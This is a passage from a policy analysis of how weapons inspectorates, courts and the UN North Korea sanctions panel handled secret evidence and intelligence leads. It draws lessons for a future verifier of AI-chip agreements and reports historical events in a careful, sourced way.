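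Despite the rule, Saddam Hussein accused UNMOVIC's inspectors in January 2003 of doing intelligence work, just as Iraq had accused UNSCOM's. No rule can stop a hostile government from making this charge. The rule was more useful for persuading other states not to believe it. UNMOVIC was still able to work, and between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003 it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before.

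Much of what these inspections produced would have been useless to a prosecutor. UNMOVIC writes that both commissions lost documents, some of them to theft. Inspectors' photographs were sometimes out of focus or unlabeled, so nobody could later tell what they showed. Some inspectors treated interview answers as court testimony, and a second translator often read a document differently from the first. These faults did limited damage in Iraq because the inspectors reported to the Security Council, not a criminal court. A verifier that may have to pass evidence to the police needs to label and store it as the police would from the first day, before it knows which cases will go to trial.

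### Iran's case against the IAEA

The IAEA has depended on national intelligence for much of what it knows about Iran's undeclared nuclear work. In November 2011 it reported that more than ten member states had supplied information. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran, which Iran had already begun to clear, held nuclear material. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. An AI verifier that arrived months after a public accusation would probably find nothing useful, because AI chips, unlike uranium, leave little trace in a building once they are removed.

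Iran's complaint that the agency leaks is also old. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iranian officials suggested that inspectors had helped to identify the victims. The dispute became far more serious on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025) reported that Iran accused the agency of siding with Western countries and providing a justification for the strikes. Under the law, which took effect in early July, Iran's Supreme National Security Council must approve every inspection.

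The Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA* reports that Iran expelled the IAEA inspectors on 4 July, while Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports that the agency withdrew them for their safety.

Iranian officials and newspapers have accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext with its report. That complaint is about timing and politics rather than a leak, since the agency was obliged to report to its board. Other accusations are about spying. Naharnet's *Iran formally suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* reports that the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* claimed documents showed the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was an Israeli spy, and said he should be executed. *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, a blog article from Savage Minds, says Tehran has accused Grossi of passing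 sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel. Iran does not appear to have published evidence that would let outsiders check either claim about Grossi.

The most careful version of the complaint is that inspections can help an attacker even if no inspector is a spy. In a November 2026 note, Iran's mission in Vienna argued that the United States, as a member of the agency's board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no guarantee against its using the information for more attacks. The United States had already bombed the sites and was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Iran's deputy foreign minister, who said that the request to visit the bombed sites was probably meant to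 find out how well American weapons had worked. An honest inspection report would contain much of that information, whatever the agency's intention.

The agency's confidential reports to its members do leak. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) described one on the day the agency circulated it, and another news agency, AFP, saw it the same day. The report seems to have contained little that would help someone plan a strike. It showed that the agency still did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began.

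In a CBS interview in June 2025, Grossi answered the charge that an agency report had provided a pretext for the war. He doubted that anyone could really believe the report had caused the war, and said its contents were not new. A detailed public answer to the charge of leaking is harder to find, and would be difficult to write, because the agency can describe its safeguards but cannot prove that no one ever passed on a file.

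Iran's argument also gives it a convenient reason to keep inspectors out. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the June 2025 strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for well over a year. A government would keep inspectors away from the uranium whether it feared another attack or planned to build a bomb.

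The strikes wrecked the three enrichment plants known to be operating, all of which inspectors had visited. Israel and the United States had been watching those plants for years with their own intelligence, so the strikes don't show that inspections helped the attackers. Other governments could still conclude that telling inspectors about a site helps an enemy to bomb it, and that suspicion may be enough to stop them from declaring a data centre.

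The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit. But Israel and the United States attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

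At that meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return. Russia and China joined Iran in saying that inspections could resume only after the hostilities and threats had ended. Iran's ambassador said Tehran had not suspended its legal obligations but would judge each inspection request separately and reconsider which inspectors it admitted, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that on 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

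### The invited inspection at Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer also fell ill. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet laboratories had developed. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain then invited the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to check the scientists' result while the police continued their investigation.

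The Skripals were in hospital and could not consent to giving blood, so an English court that decides for people in that position allowed doctors to take new samples for the OPCW. The inspectors checked the patients' identities against official documents and kept the blood under their own chain of custody, a record of everyone who handles a piece of evidence. They also collected samples from contaminated places around the city. They asked the British authorities for portions of the samples Britain had already taken, so that laboratories chosen by the OPCW could compare the results.

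So the police and the inspectors held separate evidence from the same scene, and neither had to rely on the other's handling of it. In an investigation of a hidden cluster, the police could similarly seize the disks, with the police and the verifier each keeping a full copy. Both would record a hash, a short number computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. A chip is harder to share, but both sides could photograph it and note its serial number before the police took it.

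On 12 April the OPCW published a short summary confirming Britain's identification of the chemical and noting that it was very pure. The OPCW did not name the chemical in the summary or say who had made or used it. It gave the name and structure in a fuller report to the member states. It also stated in the summary that its team had worked independently of the British investigation. The inspectors answered a technical question and left the accusation to Britain. The same division would suit an AI verifier, which could report that a hall contained 5,000 undeclared chips and let a prosecutor prove who had bought them.

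This did not protect the OPCW from attack. On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said, citing confidential information, that a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample unrelated to Salisbury, which it had prepared to test the laboratory's accuracy. Lavrov had apparently obtained genuine information about the tests and presented it without the explanation. To correct him, the OPCW had to reveal part of its quality control.

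On 13 April, the day after the summary, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian military intelligence officers who were trying to hack the OPCW. Their car was parked next to its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks in the boot. They also planned to travel to Spiez. The officers carried diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane home and did not reveal the operation until October. Russia called it a routine trip. The OPCW was also dealing with an alleged chemical attack in Syria, so the Salisbury case may not have been the only target.

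The OPCW relied on the Dutch to catch the hackers. The Dutch did so because they had a capable counter-intelligence service and wanted to protect an organisation on their territory. An AI verifier would also depend on its host country, and would have little protection if the host were one of the countries trying to hack it.

The inspectors had an easier task in Salisbury than in Iraq or Iran. Britain wanted them there, knew which places were contaminated, and expected them to confirm its result. British prosecutors later charged Russian suspects, but Russia does not extradite its citizens, so no defence lawyer has questioned the inspectors' evidence in a criminal trial.

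### Does a verifier have to use intelligence?

Acton wants inspectors and intelligence agencies to share information more often and with less controversy. He argues that states let inspectors in because they regard them as legitimate, but would never let in foreign spies. Spies are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme, so unless the two share information, inspectors don't know where to go.

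The early years in Iraq and the warehouse at Turquzabad both support him. UNSCOM's later years weaken the argument slightly, because inspectors who had built up good files could choose most sites themselves. But they already had access to hundreds of factories. An AI verifier that saw only declared data centres would learn much less about undeclared ones, so it would probably need outside intelligence for longer.

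Working with intelligence agencies can erode the legitimacy that inspectors bring to the partnership. UNSCOM lost much of its legitimacy by working closely with them, and then it could no longer offer anyone access. Acton accepts that risk, and UNMOVIC's one-way rule is a sensible response to it. But the rule covers only what inspectors deliberately give to their intelligence suppliers. It does not cover what inspectors report to their own board, which is the subject of Iran's strongest argument.

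These few cases cannot settle how much a verifier should share. Two of them took place in the same country, and wars interrupted or ended the inspections in Iraq and Iran. They are also well known largely because something went wrong. If an intelligence service gave the IAEA a good tip and nobody leaked it, there may be no public record. The cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often information leaks, or how much more intelligence states would share under a different rule. They do suggest that inspectors can keep hundreds of surprise visits secret in a hostile country, and they show that a government can shut inspectors out for more than a year over unproven leaks.

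These historical cases also resemble some AI cases more than others. Iraq and Iran faced military attack by members of the bodies that inspected them. A company hiding smuggled chips from its own government is in a very different position. Salisbury is a better guide to that case, because the host was willing, the police investigated separately and there were two sets of evidence. Iran is the closer comparison for a state's own secret data centre.

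A verifier could meet part of Iran's objection by giving its council only the conclusion, such as how many chips were unaccounted for, while the inspectors kept the floor plans, coordinates and cooling details. Council members would have to trust the inspectors more, and some would demand the details before they voted to punish anyone. The duty to share in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China even the floor plans of each other's data centres.

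## What happened when secret evidence reached criminal courts

The Salisbury case never came to trial, but Swiss and German courts had to deal with secret evidence after Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network collapsed in 2003. Khan had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment work and later supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. His network is a useful comparison for chip smuggling because its suppliers were spread over several countries, and because intelligence services, the IAEA and national prosecutors all wanted the same evidence for different purposes.

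### The ship and the Swiss family

In October 2003 a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from Dubai to Libya. American and British intelligence knew about the cargo, and the owner agreed to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers. Libya publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later and named its suppliers, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* (2008). The interception gave prosecutors physical evidence they could use without naming an informant.

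The parts reportedly came from a factory in Malaysia. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that Swiss authorities accused the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco of helping to set it up. But the Tinners had worked for the CIA. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, describes a $1 million contract with a CIA front company, dated 18 June 2003. Albright and Rietz attended the trial for the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group that had earlier assisted the Swiss prosecutors.

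Friedrich told the court that he had initiated contact with the CIA, and his answers implied that he did so in 2003. According to earlier press reports, Urs had worked for the agency since about 2000. The date matters because an informant since 2000 could say he stayed in the network to expose it, while someone who changed sides in 2003 had already been helping Libya for years.

Swiss prosecutors opened a case in October 2004 and asked IAEA experts to look at the papers police had seized. The experts found designs for nuclear weapons. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, secretly ordered officials to destroy everything seized from the family, which they did in early 2008 with the IAEA watching. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

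### Why the government destroyed the evidence

The Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced the destruction in May 2008 and said it was meant to keep the papers from terrorists. The government also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons, from keeping designs for them.

Both reasons apply to the weapon designs but not to the family's accounts, which were also destroyed. The parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence found that this happened because officials had not separated the dangerous papers from the rest in time (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, *Fall Tinner*, 2009). It also found that the cabinet first looked closely at the risk 16 months after the justice ministry learned about the designs, and that there was no concrete threat to them. Destroying the Swiss copy may not have contained the design, since ISIS reported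 that it was also on computers in Bangkok and several other cities.

A diplomat familiar with the investigation told Crail that a country able to guard billions in numbered bank accounts could guard a few CDs. The diplomat suspected that the government wanted to erase evidence of the family's links with Western intelligence. The Swiss political chronicler Hirter records the stronger claim that the CIA demanded the destruction to protect its informants.

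There is good evidence that the United States put pressure on Switzerland, but less evidence of what it wanted. Albright and Rietz write that a succession of senior American officials asked the Swiss to treat the Tinners leniently. But the United States had also suggested giving the weapon designs to a state that was allowed to have them, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors. That would have preserved the evidence, but the Swiss cabinet never considered it. According to the delegation, the cabinet expected that destroying the evidence would probably end the case.

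So the cabinet probably had a real worry about some of the papers, and saw that destroying all of them would also satisfy an ally and end an awkward trial. The cabinet never accepted this reading, and the government maintained in *Fall Tinner* (2009), a press release from the justice ministry (EJPD), that it had acted within the law.

### The copies in the archive

In spring 2006 the federal police had copied their final report and its 39 folders of attachments for the prosecutors, who put the set in an archive and forgot about it. A prosecutor came across it on 16 December 2008. The Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen (2010), the parliamentary oversight committees, published a detailed account of the next nine months.

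The cabinet wanted the IAEA to decide which pages Switzerland could lawfully keep, take custody of the rest, and give Swiss judges access to those it took. In March 2009 an IAEA expert marked the pages about weapon designs and uranium enrichment, but said the legal consequences were not for him to decide. The agency replied in June that each state had to work out its own treaty obligations. It added that a state without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess such designs, though the purpose of holding them, in this case a prosecution, was relevant. It said that only people who needed the papers should see them, and that the safest course was to destroy them once that purpose had been fulfilled. The agency declined to take custody.

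The IAEA's advice would work well for the weights of a forbidden AI model, which are also dangerous to keep and may be essential at trial. An AI agreement should name a custodian in advance, because the verifier may not want to hold the weights and a government under pressure may prefer to delete them.

On 24 June the cabinet decided to destroy the 103 pages of weapon designs (58 without duplicates) after all, and to replace each page with a sheet describing it. Judges, the accused and their lawyers could read the enrichment papers and take notes by hand, but not copy them. The committees called this absurd, because no Swiss law would have stopped a private company from owning the same papers.

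The cabinet also withheld folder 10, on the family's work with American intelligence. The justice ministry argued that the folder was no longer part of the case, because in 2007 the cabinet had refused to allow a prosecution for illegal intelligence work. The oversight delegation answered that the folder might still be relevant to the other charges. Terrorists would have had little use for it, so the decision to withhold it is the best evidence that the intelligence links affected what the court would see.

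The examining magistrate, who led the preliminary investigation, had learned of the copies at the same time as the public. He ordered the cabinet to hand them over, and it refused. The Federal Criminal Court then told him to use force if necessary and to protect any secrets by sealing the papers. On 9 July 2009 he searched the offices of the federal police with the help of the Bern cantonal police. He seized a safe that he thought contained the keys to the files but did not get the files.

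The cabinet soon agreed to wait before destroying anything more. An IAEA expert confirmed that the replacement sheets described the weapon designs correctly. He also said that the designs did not contain everything needed to build a weapon, a point the defence might well have wanted to make in court. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the government destroyed the copies after the judgments became final. IAEA representatives supervised the destruction, and the agency received a few of the enrichment papers at its request.

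### A plea bargain that suited almost everyone

Swiss prosecutors asked 18 states for legal help, according to *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, 2011). The magistrate obtained copies of some of the destroyed files, but others were lost for good, and none of the seized disks or their forensic images survived. Switzerland had earlier shared evidence with other governments, outside advisers and the IAEA, and the destruction order did not reach those copies. This sharing had increased the risk of leaks, but it also helped save the prosecution.

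After the Tinners confessed, the prosecutors agreed to an accelerated procedure in which the court would hear no evidence. Arms Control Today's *Swiss Indict Family for Nuclear Smuggling* reports that this procedure limits prison terms to five years. Three judges reluctantly accepted the bargain in September 2012. According to Swissinfo, Urs received 50 months and Marco 41. Friedrich received a suspended sentence of two years. Albright and Rietz put Marco's sentence at 2.4 years, but they also say that it matched his time in custody, which lasted more than three years, so 41 months is probably correct.

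The presiding judge said that the sentences were too low but that a full trial ran a high risk of collapsing. The missing evidence would have raised doubts about its fairness. The judges could not establish how much the family had earned, because most of the accounts were gone and the United States had given no legal help.

The secrecy may also have hurt the defendants. The prosecutors were ready to treat work for the CIA as a reason for a lighter sentence, but the judges gave it little weight, partly because the Tinners would not describe that work in court. A former informant in that position has to choose between a lighter sentence and the secrecy his old employer expects.

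The bargain protected the CIA's secrets better than the destruction had. News of the destruction led to a parliamentary inquiry, a public fight between the cabinet and the courts, and more disclosures about the CIA. Albright and Rietz argue that the case could have ended years earlier, with fewer leaks, if the US government had told the family to cooperate and plead guilty from the start.

### Why the first trial of Gotthard Lerch stopped

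Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who lived in Switzerland, was accused of supplying equipment for the same Libyan plant. JURIST's *Nuclear secrets trial begins for German engineer* (2006) reports that he was arrested after the IAEA mentioned him in its investigation of the network. His case is one of the few public examples of inspectors' work contributing to a prosecution, though the report does not make clear whether the agency sent the police a file.

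German prosecutors first wanted to charge him with treason, but dropped the charge so that Switzerland would extradite him, according to Oneindia (2006). States often refuse to extradite people for political offences. An AI agreement could face the same problem if one state treated an undeclared cluster as a national security crime and another treated it as a breach of licensing rules.

Lerch's trial opened in Mannheim in March 2006. His lawyers complained that the court would not let them take notes on secret files and had not told them whether they could use those files in court. The trial stopped in July. DW reported two years later that the court had thrown the case out because the government had withheld documents. But US Embassy Berlin's *German Court to Resume Trial Against A.Q. Khan-Linked Defendant Gotthard Lerch* (2007), a leaked diplomatic cable, instead attributes the stop to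 a dispute about which court had jurisdiction and to unanswered requests to Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa for legal help. Court officials insisted that they had only suspended the trial.

The cable is probably right that the trial was suspended, since it resumed in Stuttgart in June 2008. The two accounts of the cause are compatible, because the court may have lacked both foreign evidence and documents from its own government. Without the court's ruling, it is hard to say which problem mattered more.

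South Africa held much of the evidence, because a company there had built the piping that Lerch helped to design. By December 2007 Germany had sent it ten requests. Eight had gone unanswered. On the other two, South African officials said informally that they could not help until their own investigation was over, which the Germans thought might take three or four years. The South Africans were protecting a prosecution, so the German case could stall without anyone acting in bad faith. A German official admitted that information obtained informally probably could not be used in court.

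In October 2008 Lerch confessed in return for a sentence of five and a half years, most of which he would not serve. He also paid €3.5 million. US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) quotes a prosecutor who blamed the settlement on a lack of foreign cooperation. Foreign states had properly answered only three of 15 requests. The United States and Britain, which had exposed the network, were among those that helped only partly or not at all.

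The judge took a year off the time Lerch had to serve because the case had lasted so long. Much of the delay came from governments that the prosecutors did not control.

### When a judge finds an intelligence report too vague

German courts have also had to decide what to do when an intelligence service offers a conclusion but withholds the evidence. Mounir el-Motassadeq was convicted in Hamburg in 2003 of helping the 11 September attackers. The United States held Ramzi bin al-Shibh, who could have testified about el-Motassadeq's role, but would not let him appear. Statewatch's *11 September trials collapse* reports a defence complaint that the court could not use transcripts of bin al-Shibh's statements, even though the German interior ministry had them.

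An appeal court ordered a retrial, and its presiding judge said the American refusal had denied Motassadeq a fair trial, according to OODA Loop's *German Judges Order a Retrial for 9/11 Figure*. The United States then supplied summaries of interrogations, which let the retrial go ahead, but neither side could question the people who had been interrogated. Motassadeq was convicted again and, after another appeal, received the original 15-year sentence.

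In a case about exports to Iran, a lower court dismissed the findings of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, as "extremely vague". ISIS reports that the Federal Court of Justice disagreed in March 2009, and that the BND had given that court a supplementary report with more evidence. Evidently, the BND could safely have revealed more than it first did. An AI verifier could prepare a fuller version of each referral in advance, in case a judge asks for it.

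### The International Criminal Court stops a trial

Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, was due to stand trial at the International Criminal Court in June 2008 for using children as soldiers. Ten days before the start, the judges halted the case. The prosecutors had more than 200 documents that might help the defence, most of them from the United Nations. They had promised to keep the documents confidential, so they could not show them to Lubanga's lawyers, and the UN would not let the judges see them either.

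The promise was based on Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. The article lets a prosecutor accept information in confidence, but "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". For example, if a UN report names a village where a militia trained children, investigators can use it to find witnesses there and build the case on their testimony. The prosecutors had instead used the clause to gather material in bulk, including documents they might want to use at trial. Their promise to the UN therefore conflicted with their duty under the treaty to disclose evidence to the accused.

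The UN had people working in eastern Congo, and a leaked report could have put them or their informants in danger. But the judges could not tell whether the trial would be fair without knowing what was being held back. They ordered Lubanga's release. The appeal judges kept him in custody but agreed that the trial could not go ahead.

The impasse ended when the UN and the other suppliers agreed to let the judges read every document. The judges could then decide whether the defence needed each one, and whether a redacted version or a summary would be enough. They lifted the stay in November 2008, and the trial opened in January 2009. The court convicted Lubanga in 2012 and sentenced him to 14 years.

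Since the appeal ruling, prosecutors may still promise to keep a supplier's information from the defence unless the supplier consents, but they must accept it on terms that let the judges examine it. If the supplier then refuses disclosure, the judges must respect that and decide whether the trial can still be made fair, for example by dropping a charge. By most accounts, prosecutors also began to use such agreements more sparingly.

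An AI verifier would be in much the same position as the UN in this case. It could agree from the start that a trial judge may read whatever it gives to a prosecutor, which would prevent a late crisis. But the verifier might not own the information. If a thermal image came from a national intelligence service under originator control, as Scher and colleagues propose, the verifier would need that service to agree, before the referral, that the judge may see the image.

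The trial judges stayed the case again in July 2010, after the prosecutors refused to obey an order to identify one of their local intermediaries to the defence. The appeal judges lifted the stay three months later, ruling that the trial judges should have tried lesser sanctions first. An agreement on how documents will be used therefore does not settle whether the people who helped find them will be identified.

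### Dropping a case to keep a method

In 2015 the FBI took control of a hidden website for images of child abuse and ran it for about two weeks. Visitors used software that concealed their internet addresses, so the FBI used a program that made their computers reveal the real ones. Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington State, was among those charged as a result.

His lawyers asked for the program's full code to check whether the program had done more than the FBI claimed. The FBI provided some of the code but withheld the part that got into the computers. After hearing the government in private, the judge accepted that it had good reason to keep that part secret but also that the defence needed it, so he excluded the evidence the program had produced. In March 2017 the government asked him to dismiss the case, saying it had to choose between disclosure and dismissal and that disclosure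 was not an option at the time.

In terms of Axelrod and Iliev's model, keeping the method secret was worth more than this prosecution. The same operation led to hundreds of other prosecutions, and most of the judges in those cases did not order the FBI to reveal the code. The dismissal was also without prejudice, so the government could charge Michaud again if it no longer needed to keep the code secret.

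The result is hard to defend as justice. Michaud either escaped trial for a crime he had committed or, if innocent, spent well over a year under a serious accusation without being cleared. He also fared differently from defendants in other courts who faced the same kind of evidence, only because he had a different judge.

Prosecutors could not easily leave out the FBI's program, because it produced the evidence linking Michaud to the website. A thermal image of a warehouse would be easier to leave out, because prosecutors could use serial numbers from the racks instead. If a secret analysis of network traffic found a forbidden training run, the case would be closer to Michaud's, especially if the owner had deleted the logs that could have replaced the analysis as evidence.

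### What each remedy costs the accused

Judges and prosecutors have several ways to avoid choosing between full disclosure and dropping a case.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs the accused |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Dangerous or sensitive passages | The chance to argue about the missing passages |
| Summary approved by a judge | Sources and technical details | The original wording, including contradictions that a summary may hide |
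| Closed hearing | Secrets from the public and from other violators | Public scrutiny, and outside witnesses who might have come forward |
| Independent re-collection | The original source or method | Little, if a judge can examine the original lead |
| Plea bargain | Nearly everything a trial would have revealed | Any test of the evidence, and the chance of acquittal |

Redaction works best when guilt does not depend on the redacted details. The replacement sheets in the Tinner case could show that the family had weapon designs, but not how complete the designs were. The Federal Criminal Court warned that the sheets might not be enough for a fair trial. In an AI case, a court could replace a model's weights with their hash and a report by an independent expert. That would be adequate if the charge were possession of an undeclared model, but not if the prosecution and defence disagreed about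 what the model could do.

A judge needs to understand secret evidence to tell whether a summary of it is fair. The American Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge accept a summary of a secret document if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. The judge can rule before trial, which would help a verifier decide early whether to support a case. The Act could also cover American chip-smuggling indictments if they came to rely on classified leads. But a judge may not notice that a summary leaves out an important weakness in a detection method, such as how often it mistakes cryptocurrency mines for AI clusters. A technical expert who works for neither side could help the judge spot such omissions.

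A closed hearing keeps a method out of the newspapers, but the accused still hears about it. If he belongs to a smuggling ring, he may reveal it to the other members. The court can forbid him to repeat what he heard, but would struggle to enforce the order abroad. Excluding him from the hearing would protect the method better, but it would greatly weaken his defence, because his lawyer could not ask him whether the evidence was wrong.

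Plea bargains keep evidence secret, but they can also hide a weak case. Lerch and the Tinners had all spent long periods in custody, and their bargains let them avoid more prison. An innocent defendant in that position could be tempted to confess. A prosecutor with a weak case could be tempted to bargain too, because it can end in the same quiet settlement as a strong one. An AI verifier would also learn less from a bargain than from a trial, because no court would have tested its method.

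Independently re-collecting the evidence looks like the best choice for most cases about hidden chips. Police can start with the verifier's lead, then use their own powers to obtain meter readings, delivery records and serial numbers. But each enquiry takes time and may alert the owner.

### When a second trail becomes a cover story

Re-collection is lawful when the prosecutor and the judge can find out about the earlier lead, but it becomes concealment when the police pretend that the case began somewhere else. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had passed tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence to other officers, and that agents were trained to hide the unit's role. Officers might receive a tip to watch for a certain vehicle at a certain place, find a reason to stop it, and then describe the case as if it had begun with the traffic stop.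 Sometimes even prosecutors and judges did not know about the tip.

American officials defended this as a long-established way to protect sources, but a defendant cannot challenge something he does not know exists. If the first lead came from an illegal wiretap, a court might exclude the evidence that followed from it. If an informant was paid or had a grudge, the defence would want to tell the court. A judge who is given a false account of where the evidence came from also has no reason to ask about its real source.

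Suppose a verifier's thermal image leads the police to a warehouse. They could stop a lorry outside for a broken light, find AI chips and write in their report that they found them by chance. Or they could obtain the delivery records, tell the judge that a confidential lead prompted the enquiry, and show the judge the image in private. Both approaches keep the image out of open court, but the first deceives the court. If the deception came out later, other convictions based on the verifier's leads would be in doubt.

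The verifier may not know what the police said about how a case began. As a condition of each referral, it could require national authorities to keep a sealed record of the case's origin and give it to the trial judge. This would make deception harder to excuse as normal practice, though it would not stop a dishonest officer.

### The cases that nobody brought

These cases don't show how often secrecy prevents a conviction. A prosecutor who expects to lose a fight over disclosure may never file charges, which usually leaves no public record. We know about Michaud's case only because the government charged him before the judge ruled. Successful uses of secret leads are also hard to find, because a prosecutor who has replaced a lead with ordinary evidence has little reason to mention it.

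The Khan network gives a rough idea of what may be missing. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people, most of whom were never prosecuted. They don't show how many escaped prosecution because the evidence was secret, and there were other obstacles, such as uncooperative governments. Pakistan pardoned Khan, kept him under house arrest and refused to let the IAEA question him. Malaysia held his main middleman, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, for four years under a security law without charging him, so it never had to show a court its evidence and he never had a chance to answer it.

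## What sanctions monitoring and export checks have achieved

If a government decides not to prosecute, as Malaysia did with Khan's middleman, an outside body can still investigate and publish its findings. The UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on North Korea did this from 2009 to 2024. Its members could not search ships or freeze bank accounts, so they relied on national authorities for almost all of their work apart from writing the reports.

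### The UN panel on North Korea

The Security Council created the panel in Resolution 1874, after North Korea's second nuclear test. The UN secretary-general appointed its eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. By custom, Japan, South Korea and each of the Council's five permanent members supplied one. The panel assisted a sanctions committee of all 15 Council members. The committee decides by consensus, so if the panel recommended sanctions on a shipping company, a single government could block them.

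The experts worked from satellite images, ship-tracking data, company records and whatever governments chose to send. The resolution urged states to cooperate but set no penalty for ignoring the experts' letters, and some governments did not reply.

The arrangement worked well in July 2013, when Panama stopped the North Korean freighter Chong Chon Gang on suspicion of carrying drugs. Panamanian officers had the power to search the hold, where they found Cuban weapons, including two MiG-21 fighter jets, under sacks of sugar. The panel's experts had the knowledge to explain the cargo, which they examined in Panama, and they worked out who controlled the ship. A year later, the committee put the ship's operator on the sanctions list.

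A later prosecution was less successful. Chinpo Shipping, a small Singaporean company, had paid about US$72,000 for the freighter's passage through the Panama Canal. In January 2016, a Singapore court convicted it of breaching sanctions and of running an unlicensed money-transfer business, and fined it S$180,000. The High Court overturned the sanctions conviction in May 2017 because prosecutors had not proved that the payment could have contributed to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes, as the offence required. The licensing conviction and its S$100,000 fine remained in place. The UN had found that the shipment violated sanctions, but that did not make paying for the voyage a crime in Singapore. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it banned undeclared chips but a member's criminal law punished only helping with a forbidden training run.

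The panel's findings carried weight partly because Russian and Chinese experts helped produce them. But this also gave the Russian and Chinese governments influence over the reports. China blocked publication of a 2011 report that described missile cooperation between North Korea and Iran. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to rewrite passages about Russian violations, and then blocked the rewritten report.

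Journalists had already seen both reports. Drafts went to every government on the Council and often leaked to the press before publication, which made blocking a report less useful. But a leaked draft in which the experts recommended sanctions on a company would also have given that company time to empty its accounts.

Hackers were a more direct threat. In May 2017 Reuters reported that they had broken into one expert's computer. A warning to UN officials said the attackers' messages showed "very detailed insight" into the panel's investigations. The panel also revealed its methods in its published reports, through photographs and tracking data that showed how it had recognised disguised ships. Smugglers could learn from these details, but port officials and insurers needed them to recognise other disguised ships.

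In its last report, the panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, according to The Korea Times (2024). These figures include only the suspicious activity the panel knew about, so they don't show how much it missed.

### How one vote ended it

The panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, and any permanent member of the Council could veto the renewal. None did for 14 years, until Russia vetoed it on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

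The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the arguments. Russia's representative said the panel had become "a weapon", and that it printed biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The American representative replied that Russia wanted to silence the panel because it had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

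The timing supports the American explanation, since North Korea was supplying Russia with munitions for its war in Ukraine. Russia's complaint about bias is hard to reconcile with the fact that the panel had always included a Russian. But Russia also made a policy argument, with some support from China, that sanctions without an end date had not brought North Korea into negotiations.

Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes how Council members tried to save the panel by postponing the vote for several days to keep negotiating. According to Malta's delegate, the draft already made the panel's midterm report confidential as a concession. Greater secrecy could not satisfy Russia, which objected to the investigation itself and also wanted the sanctions to expire after a year. South Korea called the proposed expiry completely unacceptable.

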